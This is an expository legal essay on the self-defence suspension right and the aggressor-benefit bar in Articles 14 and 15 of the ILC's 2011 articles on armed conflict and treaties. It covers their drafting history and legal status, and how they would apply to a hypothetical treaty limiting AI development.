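# Self-defence suspension and the bar on aggressor benefit: Articles 14 and 15 of the ILC's 2011 articles on armed conflict and treaties, and limits on AI development

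## What war does to treaties under the 2011 articles

International law has few written rules on what happens to treaties when war breaks out. The fullest set is the 18 draft articles adopted in 2011 by the International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of 34 legal experts. Article 14 lets a state that is defending itself suspend treaty obligations that interfere with its defence. Article 15 bars an aggressor from ending or suspending treaty obligations to its own advantage. Both rules would bear on whether an agreement between two rival states to limit the development of artificial intelligence still binds them if they go to war and each claims to be defending itself. Nobody has yet had to decide such a case.

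An AI development limit is a treaty obligation that restricts the building of AI systems, such as a cap on the computing power used in one training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data). News coverage up to the start of December 2026 mentions no treaty in force that contains one. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The Dutch government's treaty database, in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. UN talks on weapons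 that pick their own targets ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and the 2011 articles cover only written agreements. OpenAI's 30 November call for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, reported in A News's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), was addressed to other developers, not states. A treaty limiting AI development is therefore still hypothetical, and its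 drafters can specify in the text how war would affect it.

### The gap in the Vienna Convention

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for how states make, interpret and end treaties, but its Article 73 leaves open any question about a treaty that may arise "from the outbreak of hostilities between States".

The ILC, whose members the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law, prepared the text on which the Vienna Convention is based, and in 1963 it deliberately left out the effects of war on treaties. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) gives the reason. Studying the subject would have forced the ILC to consider the UN Charter's rules on the use of force, and so whether a particular use was lawful. The diplomats at the Vienna conference then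 added Article 73, which expressly leaves the question open.

It stayed there for decades. The ILC added the topic to its programme only in 2004 and finished work on it in 2011, as the Swiss jurist Lucius Caflisch recounts in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, his introductory note for the United Nations. The 2011 articles are not a treaty. They draw on court rulings, state practice, legal writing and a 1985 resolution of the Institute of International Law, a private association of jurists.

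### Suspension, termination and withdrawal

War can lead to a treaty's suspension, a country's withdrawal from it, or its termination, and which of these happens determines what is left of the treaty after the war. For example, ten countries might agree in a postal treaty to deliver one another's letters, and two of them might later go to war. If the two suspend the treaty between themselves, they stop delivering each other's mail, but the treaty still exists, both keep delivering letters for the other eight, and their duty to each other can resume after the war. If one country withdraws, it leaves for good and owes no further deliveries, while the treaty continues among the other nine. Termination ends the treaty itself, either for all ten or only between a particular pair.

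In January 1948 the British Foreign Office wrote, in a letter the ILC reproduces, that the Second World War had only suspended multilateral technical treaties between the belligerents. It thought these treaties, such as the postal and telegraphic conventions, had revived automatically with the peace. The US State Department took a similar view that month. It held that the war had interrupted such treaties only between opposing belligerents, and that they had stayed in force among allies, among neutrals, and between belligerents and neutrals.

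A treaty is harder to restore after termination than after suspension. Under Article 13 of the 2011 articles, the former parties can revive a terminated treaty only by agreement. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy provided for such revival by giving each Allied power six months to name the treaties it wished to revive. If a state has suspended a treaty on the ordinary grounds in Article 6, those grounds no longer apply once the war ends, and any party may then call for the treaty to resume without a new agreement. If two recent enemies had agreed to cap AI training, it could therefore matter a great deal whether they had suspended the cap or terminated it.

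### The order of inquiry

The starting rule, in Article 3, is that an armed conflict does not *ipso facto* (by that fact alone) end or suspend a treaty, whether between the states at war or between one of them and a state at peace. "Armed conflict" covers any resort to armed force between states, with or without a declaration of war, as well as prolonged fighting between a government and organized armed groups. The ILC also meant it to cover a blockade, or an occupation that meets no armed resistance.

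Courts did not always take this view. In 1817 the British High Court of Admiralty called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations end at the first hostility. Six years later the US Supreme Court was more careful, holding that war at most suspends treaties that establish permanent rights and provide for war as well as peace. In *Karnuth v. United States* (1929) it listed obligations that survive war, such as boundary settlements and rules for the conduct of war. It contrasted these with treaties of friendship and alliance "having a political character", which war was generally thought to annul.

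Under Article 3, war no longer ends a treaty automatically, which is a break with the 1817 view. But the article does not presume that treaties continue in wartime. The ILC considered that presumption and rejected it, partly because it doubted that existing law went so far. A state that wants to be free of a treaty has to act, beginning with notice to the other parties under Article 9. If no state gives notice, Caflisch explains, the treaty continues to apply. Once a belligerent acts, any reason for the treaty to survive has to come from Articles 4 to 7, which the ILC arranged in order of priority.

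Under Article 4, if a treaty contains provisions on how it operates in armed conflict, those provisions apply. States have long written such clauses. Article 24 of the 1785 treaty of friendship and commerce between Prussia and the United States, for example, made clear that war would not affect the treaty's humanitarian provisions. Depending on its terms and scope, such a clause can settle, without further inquiry, whether the treaty continues. The ILC conceded that Article 4 may, strictly speaking, be redundant, but kept it for clarity. It may still be the most useful of the 18 articles for an AI treaty, because it lets the drafters decide what happens to the treaty in war.

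Most treaties have no clause on their operation in wartime, or an unclear one. Article 5 then applies the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, by which the ILC chiefly meant Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention. Under those articles, interpreters give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose, with the drafting history as a supplementary aid. The ILC refused to add a reference to the parties' intentions. It observed that drafters rarely reveal any intention about war, and that states at the Vienna conference had already preferred an objective test of meaning to a subjective one. So if the preamble of an AI treaty describes uncontrolled development as a danger to every state at all times, an interpreter could fairly conclude that the parties' obligations continue in wartime. If the preamble instead presents the limits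 as a step in improving relations between two rivals, the case that they continue is much weaker.

When the text gives no conclusive answer, Article 6 extends the inquiry to all relevant factors. These include the nature of the treaty (its subject matter, object and purpose, content and number of parties) and the characteristics of the conflict (its territorial extent, scale and intensity, duration and, in a civil war, the degree of outside involvement). Caflisch gives the example of air transport agreements, which may well continue outside the zones of hostilities even though no airline can fly through the fighting. The ILC took no firm position on the number of parties, but suggested as a matter of policy that the effects on a treaty with many parties at peace should be kept small.

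Article 6 does not assign weights to these factors. The ILC thought treaties varied too much for closer guidance to be practicable, and it warned that some factors will matter more than others in a given case. The outcome is fairly easy to guess in extreme cases. A cap on AI training among sixty states should survive a short border clash between two of them. A cap that binds only two great powers is much less likely to survive a long war between them across several regions. In cases between these extremes, competent lawyers could apply Article 6 in good faith and disagree.

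Article 7 gives the argument about subject matter something firmer to stand on. It points to an annex that lists twelve types of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue, in whole or in part, during armed conflict:

- treaties on the law of armed conflict, including humanitarian law
- treaties that create a permanent regime or status, including boundaries
- multilateral law-making treaties
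- treaties that set up international courts to try crimes such as genocide
- friendship, commerce and navigation treaties, along with agreements on private rights
- human rights treaties
- environmental treaties
- treaties on international watercourses
- treaties on aquifers
- the founding treaties of international organizations
- treaties on the peaceful settlement of disputes
- treaties on diplomatic and consular relations

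Treaties in the listed categories are presumed to survive armed conflict, though the presumption can be rebutted. The ILC acknowledged that the list rests on the available state practice, especially that of the United States, and on the work of several generations of legal writers. It expected little further evidence to emerge. Caflisch also acknowledges that the list includes some categories for which practice is scant.

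The annex does not list arms control treaties or treaties that limit the development of any technology. The list is only indicative, so the omission does not mean that such treaties lapse. But they have no presumption of continued operation of their own, so their defenders must argue that they fit a listed category or else rely on Article 6.

The multilateral law-making treaty is probably the ILC category that best suits a treaty limiting AI development. The ILC adopted the British jurist Lord McNair's definition of these as treaties that lay down rules for the parties' future conduct without setting up an international regime, status or system. A treaty among many states capping training runs could fit that definition. The practice the ILC cites offers less support, since it concerns conventions on health, drugs, industrial property, air navigation and the post, and the American and British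 letters of 1948 both referred to technical or non-political treaties. A limit on a technology over which great powers compete would be hard to describe as non-political.

However, the Foreign Office reasoned that war suspends a technical convention only because enemies cannot carry it out once normal peaceful relations have stopped. A postal service between two countries, for example, needs both to run it. A training cap only requires each side to refrain from something, which a state can do in wartime without its enemy's help. On that reasoning, war gives no cause to suspend the cap. A state would have to object instead that keeping the cap is too great a military disadvantage, which is closer to the objection that Article 14 recognizes.

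If the AI treaty also founded an inspection agency, that part of it could arguably survive a war as the founding treaty of an international organization. The ILC noted, however, that the implication of survival may cover only some of a treaty's provisions. The agency could therefore remain in place when the cap it was set up to monitor no longer applied.

### The Charter's rules on force, and two articles that stand apart

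Articles 3 to 7 apply regardless of who started the war, but the UN Charter treats an attacker and its victim very differently. Article 2(4) forbids member states to attack another state's territory or political independence by force, or to threaten to do so. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The victim may use force itself (individual self-defence), and other states may come to its aid (collective self-defence). States acting in self-defence must immediately report their actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain international peace and security.

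The UN Security Council can determine that a state has threatened or broken the peace or committed an act of aggression, and it can then impose sanctions or authorize force. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, its binding decisions prevail over members' other treaty obligations, and Article 16 of the 2011 articles preserves that priority. Each of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such a decision.

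Articles 14 and 15 apply the UN Charter's distinction between attacker and victim to the law of treaties. Article 14 allows a state lawfully defending itself to suspend a treaty, wholly or partly, so far as performing it is incompatible with that defence, but gives it no power to terminate the treaty. Under Article 15, a state that has committed aggression may not terminate, withdraw from or suspend a treaty because of the war it has caused, if doing so would benefit it.

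The ILC considered including the lawfulness of the force among the factors in Article 6, but decided to deal with it in Articles 14 to 16, in a final part of the text on the links between treaty law and other fields such as the UN Charter. It explained that Article 14 was needed to prevent an imbalance, in which an aggressor that had ignored the ban on force could insist that its victim perform every treaty to the letter, and so deprive the victim of part of its defence. The victim may therefore suspend even a treaty that passes every test in Articles 3 to 7. But Article 14 is subject to Articles 6 and 7, and a state acting in self-defence cannot use it to escape rules designed for war, such as the Geneva Conventions.

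Under the order of inquiry, a lawyer can work out what happens to a treaty's cap on AI development without asking which of the two rivals attacked. But once either rival invokes Article 14, or accuses the other under Article 15, someone has to decide which one attacked, a question the ILC was unwilling to take up in 1963.

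## How the two rules were drafted and what authority they have

The ILC took both rules from *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, a resolution that the Institute of International Law (Institut de Droit International) adopted at Helsinki on 28 August 1985. Article 7 of the resolution became the ILC's Article 14, and Article 9 became Article 15.

The International Law Commission (ILC) adopted a provisional version of the articles in 2008, published as the chapter *Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* in that year's annual report. It sent this draft to governments for comment and adopted the final articles in 2011. The self-defence rule was Article 13 in the 2008 draft and became Article 14, while the aggressor bar was Article 15 in both versions.

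| | 1985 resolution | 2008 draft | 2011 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state acting in self-defence may suspend | All or part of a treaty that is incompatible with its defence | The same | All or part of a treaty, so far as the treaty's operation is incompatible with its defence |
| If the Security Council later finds that this state was the aggressor | The suspension is subject to the consequences | No provision | No provision |
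| What an aggressor may not do for its own benefit | Terminate or suspend a treaty | Terminate, withdraw from or suspend a treaty | The same as in 2008 |
| Which war the aggressor bar covers | No link to a particular war | Any armed conflict | The armed conflict that results from the aggression |

Most of these changes are modest. In 1985 the condition of incompatibility applied to the treaty as a whole, so a state could argue that one incompatible clause entitled it to suspend all of it. The words "so far as" make that argument harder. In 2008 the ILC added withdrawal to the aggressor bar, in line with the rest of that draft, which usually lists termination, withdrawal and suspension together. The addition matters for treaties with many parties, because a single state normally leaves such a treaty by withdrawing from it. The ILC later added the link to a particular war in response to a government's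 comment. The most substantial change is the omission of the provision in the second row.

### The deleted proviso

Under the 1985 resolution, a defending state could suspend a treaty "subject to any consequences resulting from a later determination by the Security Council" that the state was the aggressor. The ILC dropped this proviso in 2008, a few weeks after its drafters had accepted it.

The topic's first special rapporteur, the member who prepares drafts for the others to debate, was the British jurist Ian Brownlie. His *First report on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (Brownlie, 2005) set out the Institute's articles but proposed nearly the opposite. Its draft Article 10 did not mention self-defence and provided that the lawfulness of the parties' conduct would not affect whether a treaty ended or was suspended. Brownlie argued that, without an authoritative finding, one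 state's assertion that the other had acted illegally would be self-serving and would unsettle treaty relations. He also wanted to keep the project away from the law on the use of force, which had deterred the ILC in 1963.

In the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, eight states (Algeria, China, France, Greece, Iran, Japan, Malaysia and Morocco) raised concerns that the draft could leave an aggressor and its victim in the same legal position. Brownlie (2007), in his *Third report on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, thought that his critics had misunderstood him. He had meant only that war does not automatically end treaties, whoever started it, and he had not changed the law on the use of force. He still replaced the draft with the exact text of the Institute's Article 7, including its proviso.

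Britain had supported him. It agreed that an aggressor should not benefit from its aggression, but it did not think a project on treaty law was the right place to review the law on the use of force. It also shared his worry about letting a state out of its treaties based on a "simple, unilateral assertion" that the other side had used force illegally.

In the debate recorded in the International Law Commission's *Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (2007), Brownlie still maintained that his first position had been analytically correct, since it is not always clear at the outbreak of a war who the aggressor is. Members welcomed the new article as a step in the right direction, but some also wanted the Institute's rule against aggressor benefit, and one suggestion was a faster procedure for a victim that needed to suspend a treaty. Brownlie called his text a careful compromise and warned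 that going further might take the ILC into "uncharted juridical territory". The 2008 draft included the bar on aggressor benefit but no special procedure for victims. It had one rule on notice for every state at war, under which notice took effect when the other parties received it.

The International Law Commission's *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, an online guide to the documents, gives the dates of the deletion. The Drafting Committee, a smaller group that settles wording, adopted a text of the self-defence article on 4 June 2008, and the full Commission took up the Committee's report two days later. In the Commission's *Summary record of the 3058th meeting* (2010), Lucius Caflisch, Brownlie's successor as special rapporteur, said that the Committee had adopted the Institute's article unchanged, and that the full Commission had opposed it because of the proviso and sent it back.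 He did not name the members who had objected. By 10 July the Committee had a new text without the proviso, and the Commission adopted it with the rest of the draft on 17 July.

He wanted to leave the proviso out in 2010 too, and gave the meeting reasons of uneven quality. One was that the ILC could not constantly change its mind, which is a reason to finish a text but has little to do with the proviso's merits. Another was that the articles concerned the law of treaties, so a clause on later Council findings might exceed the ILC's mandate. This objection is hard to reconcile with the two rules, because both already depend on who used force lawfully.

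His better reason was that the draft already had an article on Security Council decisions, now Article 16. But the Institute also had such an article and still saw a use for the proviso. Article 16 gives the parties no guidance on what happens to a treaty suspended by a state that had no right to suspend it.

Removing the proviso does not protect a state whose claim of self-defence later fails. Caflisch pointed out that a state which believes or claims that it is defending itself does not always meet the conditions for self-defence, and that its suspension of a treaty might then be illegal. The suspension might also be unjustified because the treaty never hindered the state's defence, or it might harm third states. This fits the wording of Article 14, which gives the right to suspend to a state exercising self-defence in accordance with the Charter, so a state that honestly but wrongly believes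 it is doing so does not have that right.

Suppose that in March a state suspends an air transport agreement, claiming self-defence, and closes its airspace to a neighbour's airlines. In September, a tribunal finds that there had been no armed attack. Article 14 therefore never applied. Unless the state can show that Articles 3 to 7 or an ordinary ground in the Vienna Convention allowed the suspension, the closure was a breach from March onwards, and the state may owe compensation.

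In one respect the deletion may have left such a state more exposed. The proviso mentioned only a Security Council finding that the state was an aggressor, so a lawyer could have argued that a suspension was valid until the Council made one. Nothing in the 2011 text supports that reading. Any court with jurisdiction could therefore decide that the claim had failed, and on narrower grounds than aggression, such as a disproportionate use of force. This helps little when neither a court nor the Council ever rules and, as the ILC member Shinya Murase objected, both sides claim self-defence.

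### What governments said about the 2008 draft

Governments had until the start of 2010 to comment on the draft. On 5 July that year, Caflisch went through their comments on the two rules without naming the states.

One state wanted the right to suspend treaties in self-defence to stay within the general rules on which treaties survive a war, on the ground that a state could not have a wider power of suspension in self-defence than in armed conflict generally. Taken literally, that would make the self-defence rule almost redundant, since the general rules already cover any state at war. Another proposal was to make clear, at least in the commentary, that the right did not cover treaties made for war, such as the Geneva Conventions. Caflisch thought neither point was needed, but he suggested that a cross-reference to the general articles would improve the text. In 2011 the ILC dealt with both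 points in the official commentary, though Article 14 itself has no cross-reference.

The aggressor bar drew more criticism. Several states endorsed the principle, but some wanted to delete the reference to General Assembly resolution 3314, the 1974 definition of aggression. They thought it could hinder later development of the definition and might encourage states to label their enemies aggressors unilaterally. Caflisch found neither argument very relevant, and the ILC kept the reference. His description of how the bar would work does address the concern about labels. He said that, procedurally, the characterization of a state as an aggressor depended on the Security Council, and that until the Council made a determination, the accused state could act within the general rules. This means the bar has no effect when the Council makes no finding.

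One comment identified a drafting error in the 2008 wording, which would have treated a state that had once committed aggression as an aggressor in every later conflict, even one in which it was the victim. Caflisch proposed limiting the bar to conflicts that result from the aggression, and the ILC did so in 2011.

Caflisch made no other concessions. One state had argued that in a long war, an aggressor's gains from leaving a treaty may not be due to the aggression alone. Caflisch appreciated the subtlety but thought that accepting the argument would amount to approving the aggressor's actions. Another state wanted to separate the effects of a war on treaties from the question of what had caused the war, which is close to Brownlie's original position. Caflisch took this as a call to delete articles and rejected it. He also preferred to limit the bar to aggression rather than extend it to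 every use of force that Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits. He offered wording in case the ILC disagreed, but the ILC agreed with him.

Delegations returned to some of these points in the autumn of 2011, after the ILC had finished its work. According to the UN Secretariat's *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2012), they welcomed both articles. One suggestion was that Article 14 could have allowed termination as well as suspension. There was still support for extending Article 15 to all unlawful force, and one delegation insisted that nobody should read the article as exempting illegal force short of aggression. There was also a complaint that the articles did not deal properly with disputes or with what happens when another party objects to a suspension.

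### Custom or proposal

The General Assembly has not turned the 2011 articles into a treaty. In December 2011 it took note of them, annexed them to resolution 66/99 and commended them to governments, leaving open whether it would adopt them later. Several delegations had favoured a convention, others had expressly opposed one, and a third group had preferred to see first whether states would apply the articles. In 2014 the Assembly commended the articles again and asked for written comments on what to do next.

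In 2017 the General Assembly emphasized the articles' value as guidance and invited states to use them as a reference. It decided to return to the subject "at an appropriate time", without naming a session as it had on the two earlier occasions. The ILC's online guide, last updated in June 2022, lists no further action by the Assembly.

Unless a state has joined a treaty that adopts them, the two rules bind it only if they reflect customary international law, the practice that states follow consistently because they believe the law requires it. Jure Zrilič, a law lecturer, doubts that much of the text does. In *Armed Conflicts and the Law of Treaties* (2022), he argues that many provisions are still heavily contested and ambiguous because the ILC was trying to develop the law as well as record it, and he expects this to discourage states from using them.

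His strongest example is the duty to give notice in Article 9. The UN Secretariat found no such duty in the older law when it studied state practice, and thought its absence might be the most important difference between the effects of war on treaties and the ordinary grounds for ending them. He also points to the list of treaty types behind Article 7, which Algeria, Sudan, Bangladesh and Iran were still criticizing in 2017.

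The first international tribunal to apply the articles took the other view. In *Guris v. Syria* (2020), a Turkish construction company claimed compensation under an investment treaty between Turkey and Syria after armed groups seized and looted its two cement plants. Syria replied that the war had suspended the treaty in 2011, with no need for notice. The tribunal held that the treaty was still in operation. Syria had given no notice, and the tribunal added that notice would not have changed the result. It treated Article 3, under which war does not automatically suspend a treaty, as customary law, and found that the parties had meant some of the treaty's clauses for wartime.

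Zrilič's criticism of the tribunal on notice is persuasive, because in *Racke* the European Court of Justice had accepted that the European Economic Community could suspend a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia without prior notice. He also objects that a few clauses written for wartime do not show that the whole treaty continues. The tribunal's position on Article 3 is easier to defend. In 1983 the American jurist Herbert Briggs called the same rule "established international law", in a passage Brownlie quoted, and even Zrilič accepts that some parts of the 2011 articles may reflect custom.

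None of this establishes the status of Articles 14 and 15. According to Zrilič, the tribunal relied on Articles 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, even though Syria had accused Turkey of involvement in the war. State practice supporting the two rules is also hard to find. In 2005 the ILC asked governments for examples of their practice on the whole topic, and two years later none had replied. When Brownlie proposed the self-defence article in 2007, he cited no case of a state suspending a treaty on that ground. Caflisch cited no cases for either rule when he presented them in 2010, and said both were meant to bring a moral dimension into the law.

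The little practice that exists sometimes treats the two sides alike. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held that the war between those countries had suspended Ethiopia's duty to pay pensions to former employees who had become Eritreans. It relied partly on the customary rights of states at war to stop financial dealings with the enemy. Either side can use that reasoning, regardless of which attacked first.

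But the right of self-defence is itself well-established law, and it would be odd if a treaty could take away the means of exercising it. No state seems to have argued that an aggressor should profit from leaving a treaty, and even Britain, which wanted the law on force kept out of the project, accepted the general proposition that it should not. Still, agreeing with a principle in a UN committee is very different from acting on it as law. Article 103 of the Charter does not supply the missing authority either, because it gives priority to obligations under the Charter, and self-defence is a right rather than an obligation.

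It is safest to assume that most states accept the idea behind each rule and that the details are proposals. For example, Article 14 allows only suspension, and the bar in Article 15 applies only if the aggressor would benefit. A state that relied on either article in a dispute would have to argue for these details.

Ukraine's conduct before the full-scale invasion is awkward evidence for Article 14's authority. In 2018 Ukraine ended its friendship treaty with Russia by declining to renew it, citing Russia's military aggression as a material breach under the Vienna Convention. Article 14 could not have ended the treaty, but it could have supported a suspension from 2014, when Russia took Crimea. Zrilič wonders why Ukraine never invoked the law on the effects of war in those years. He suggests that it may have wanted to preserve relations with Russia, or that its officials may not have known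 of the argument or thought it would succeed.

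## The right to suspend a treaty in self-defence

Article 14 lets a state that is defending itself "in accordance with the Charter" suspend all or part of a treaty, but only "insofar as" performing the treaty is incompatible with its defence. Incompatibility is the hardest condition to apply. The other terms determine who may suspend, how much of a treaty, and for how long, and a state can fail to meet any of them.

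### Who may suspend, and when

The right belongs to the victim of an attack and, through collective self-defence, to the states that come to its aid. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held that allies may act in collective self-defence only if the victim declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. An ally that joins the war uninvited therefore has no right to suspend a treaty under Article 14.

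Each state may suspend only its own treaties, and only where they hinder its own part in the defence. A country that sends fighter squadrons to help an invaded neighbour could suspend an agreement with the invader that closes one of its own airbases to combat aircraft, but it could not suspend its tax treaty with the invader merely because its neighbour is at war. It is less clear whether an ally that sends weapons or money but no troops may suspend treaties on this ground, because lawyers disagree about whether such help counts as collective self-defence. If it does not, the ally needs a different legal basis.

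Article 14 covers only self-defence "in accordance with the Charter", which requires an armed attack. In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the ICJ distinguished the gravest uses of force, which count as armed attacks, from lesser ones such as a frontier incident. A government that loses two border guards in a shooting may have a good claim against its neighbour, but it probably has no right of self-defence and so cannot suspend a treaty under Article 14. Whether a state may act in self-defence before an attack occurs is disputed.

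The force must also be necessary to meet the attack and proportionate to it. Article 51 of the Charter does not mention these conditions, which come from customary law and apply throughout the war. If the victim drives the invader out and then marches on the invader's capital, its use of force may stop being self-defence, in which case its treaty suspensions would lose their basis.

Article 51 also requires a report to the Security Council. In 1986 the ICJ treated a missing report as possible evidence that a state had not believed its own claim of self-defence, but not as forfeiting the right. A state that does not report can probably still suspend treaties, but it will find the suspension harder to defend.

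### What the right covers

Without Article 14, an attacker could insist that its victim continue supplying it with fuel under a pipeline treaty, or keep a port open to its ships. The ILC wanted to prevent this kind of imbalance. The article does not require suspension, so the victim may continue to perform the treaty.

Lucius Caflisch told the International Law Commission in 2010 that Articles 70 and 72 of the Vienna Convention, on the consequences of ending and suspending treaties, applied by analogy. Under Article 72, suspension releases both sides from the suspended duties towards each other but leaves the rest of their legal relationship intact. The parties must not obstruct the treaty's resumption.

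Suspension releases both states from the treaty, which can harm the victim. If the victim suspends an agreement that keeps both navies out of a shared gulf, the attacker's warships may enter too, as far as that agreement is concerned. The aggressor bar in Article 15 does not seem to help, because it stops the attacker from suspending the treaty, and here the victim suspended it.

Some ILC members wanted a wider right. In the ILC's *Summary record of the 2929th meeting* (2007), Paula Escarameia said that a state exercising self-defence could denounce a treaty, ending its participation permanently. She also pointed out that the Vienna Convention does not include self-defence among its grounds for suspension and treats that list as complete. Article 73 of the Convention probably answers that point, because it leaves the effects of hostilities open. But the ILC did not extend the right to termination.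 Suspension gives a victim state the relief it needs while it is fighting. To leave permanently, the state has to use another ground, such as a material breach by the other side, which Article 18 of the 2011 articles preserves.

Article 14 does not apply to civil wars, because it refers to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. A government fighting rebels can rely only on Articles 3 to 7. Caflisch thought that an internal conflict usually leaves a state temporarily or partly unable to perform its treaty obligations, whereas a war between states could be an "earthquake" for both. But if a neighbour sends its army to fight beside the rebels, that may be an armed attack, and the government could then suspend treaties with the neighbour under Article 14.

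Suspension also does not release a state from duties that exist outside the treaty. Article 10 sets out this rule for all treaties affected by war. For example, a country that suspends a consular treaty with its attacker must still respect the customary rules that protect consuls and their archives.

### The limit in Articles 6 and 7

The International Law Commission made Article 14 subject to Articles 6 and 7 because a consequence that nobody would tolerate in armed conflict generally is no more acceptable in self-defence. It gave the example of the Geneva Conventions, which are an easy case because states wrote them for war. It is much less clear how the limit applies to a treaty on rivers or trade.

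On a strict reading, this limit makes Article 14 almost redundant, because the victim could suspend only the treaties that any state at war may suspend. Donald McRae saw this problem in 2007, when he suspected that the draft self-defence article merely spelled out, for the victim, a right that the aggressor already had by implication. The ILC later added the aggressor bar, which meets part of his complaint, but only if the Security Council finds aggression.

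On a looser reading, Article 14 lets a state under attack suspend a treaty obligation that would otherwise continue under Article 6. The factors in Article 6 include the number of parties to the treaty and the scale and duration of the war. In the first week of a small war, they could all favour keeping a treaty in operation, even though one clause stops the victim from moving its air defences. Article 14 would release it from that clause. Article 7 allows for this, because the treaties on its list may continue "in whole or in part". A river treaty, one of the listed types, could continue while a state under attack stopped publishing water levels at the places where enemy troops might cross.

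On this looser reading, Articles 6 and 7 rule out only what no state may do in any war, such as abandoning the rules on prisoners. The ILC's choice of example supports this reading. But its statement that Article 14 is "subject to" the two articles is broad, and opposing counsel would certainly quote it in favour of the stricter reading.

Some members worried that states would use the right too freely. Edmundo Vargas Carreño cited the declarations France made when it signed the protocols to the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America. France had said it would no longer consider itself bound if a party to the treaty attacked its territories with conventional weapons. He found it disquieting that, on one reading of the draft, a country could be entitled to use nuclear weapons. One remedy he mentioned was to add treaties on weapons of mass destruction to the list of treaties that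 survive war, but the final list does not include them.

### Treaties with states at peace

Article 14 mainly concerns treaties between an attacker and its victim. The ILC thought cases involving treaties with uninvolved states might be less common, but it did not exclude them. The test is whether performing the treaty hinders the defence, whoever the other party is. For example, a country under attack may have promised a neutral neighbour a fixed share of its diesel, which its tanks now need, or given the neighbour's airlines a route that crosses the front.

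In both cases the neighbour has done nothing wrong, so the victim should suspend as little as it can. The ILC warned in its commentary on Article 6 that a war does not necessarily affect a treaty with a third state in the same way as a treaty between enemies.

A treaty with many parties raises a further difficulty, because a state cannot suspend some obligations towards its attacker alone. It can stop delivering its enemy's post and keep delivering everyone else's. But if ten states agree to keep their armies below 100,000 soldiers each, and one exceeds the limit to fight off another, the change affects all nine others. The eight states at peace lose what they bargained for, and their objection is more sympathetic than the attacker's.

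### Notice and objection

Article 14 has no procedure of its own. The ILC did not change whatever rules apply to notice, objection, time limits and peaceful settlement. In the 2011 articles, those rules are in Article 9.

A state that intends to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties or the depositary, which is the government or organization that keeps the treaty's official text. The notice takes effect when the other parties receive it, unless it names a later date. Any party may object within a reasonable time. If one does, the states concerned must seek a solution by the peaceful means in Article 33 of the Charter, which include negotiation, mediation, arbitration and court proceedings. Any duty to settle disputes that remained in force after war broke out continues to apply.

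The International Law Commission's 2008 draft did not include the time limit or the duty to seek a settlement. In 2011 the Commission conceded that deadlines were somewhat unrealistic in wartime, but it feared that having none would lead to endless disputes over the effect of notices. It left whoever settles the dispute to decide what counts as a "reasonable" time, based on factors such as those in Article 6.

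Article 9 and its commentary are not quite consistent on whether a state may suspend a treaty before an objection to its notice is settled. Under the article, the notice takes effect on receipt. In the commentary, the International Law Commission (ILC) adds that the state may take the announced step if no objection arrives within a reasonable time, and that an objection leaves the issue open until it is settled. Applied literally, this would let an attacker hold its victim to a treaty simply by objecting, which would defeat the purpose of Article 14. The passage resembles Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, on which the ILC modelled Article 9, and may have been carried over from it. The better view is that the victim may stop performing the treaty once the other state receives its notice. A later settlement would then decide whether the victim had been entitled to stop.

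Even this procedure may be too much to expect of a state under attack. ILC members raised similar doubts in 2007, when the draft still relied on the slower procedure in the Vienna Convention. Article 65 of that Convention requires a state to allow at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. Escarameia observed that in war every case is urgent, and suggested simple notification followed by automatic suspension. McRae thought it highly unlikely that states at war would give notice, let alone wait three months. Maurice Kamto suggested that a war of aggression might suspend treaties automatically unless the victim chose to keep them. Under his rule the victim would not have to give notice, but other states would have to guess which treaties it was still performing and which side was the victim.

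McRae's doubt about waiting was well founded, but giving notice is a small burden. A foreign ministry that can report to the Security Council can also send a letter listing the treaties the state is suspending, through a neutral embassy if necessary. The state may, however, have a good military reason to delay. For example, announcing the suspension of a ban on troops on a certain island would reveal where it plans to send them. In the first days of the conflict, it may also not know which treaties will hinder its defence.

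The duty to seek a settlement is reasonable between the victim and a neutral state, which still have embassies in each other's capitals and an interest in good relations. It is less realistic between enemies, who are unlikely to mediate a dispute over a pipeline agreement while their armies are fighting.

A victim of aggression that gives no notice may still have a legal defence. In the International Law Commission's 2010 debate, Shinya Murase pointed out that Article 21 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility already covered self-defence. Under Article 21, an act is not wrongful if it is a lawful measure of self-defence. A state that gave no notice could therefore accept that the treaty was still in operation but argue that its failure to perform it was not wrongful. Fitzmaurice's *Fourth report on the Law of Treaties* (1959), part of the Commission's earlier work on treaties,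 similarly listed legitimate military self-defence, along with impossibility and civil disturbances, among the circumstances that justify a state in not performing a treaty. But relying on this defence gives the other parties no warning, and the state has to prove it afterwards.

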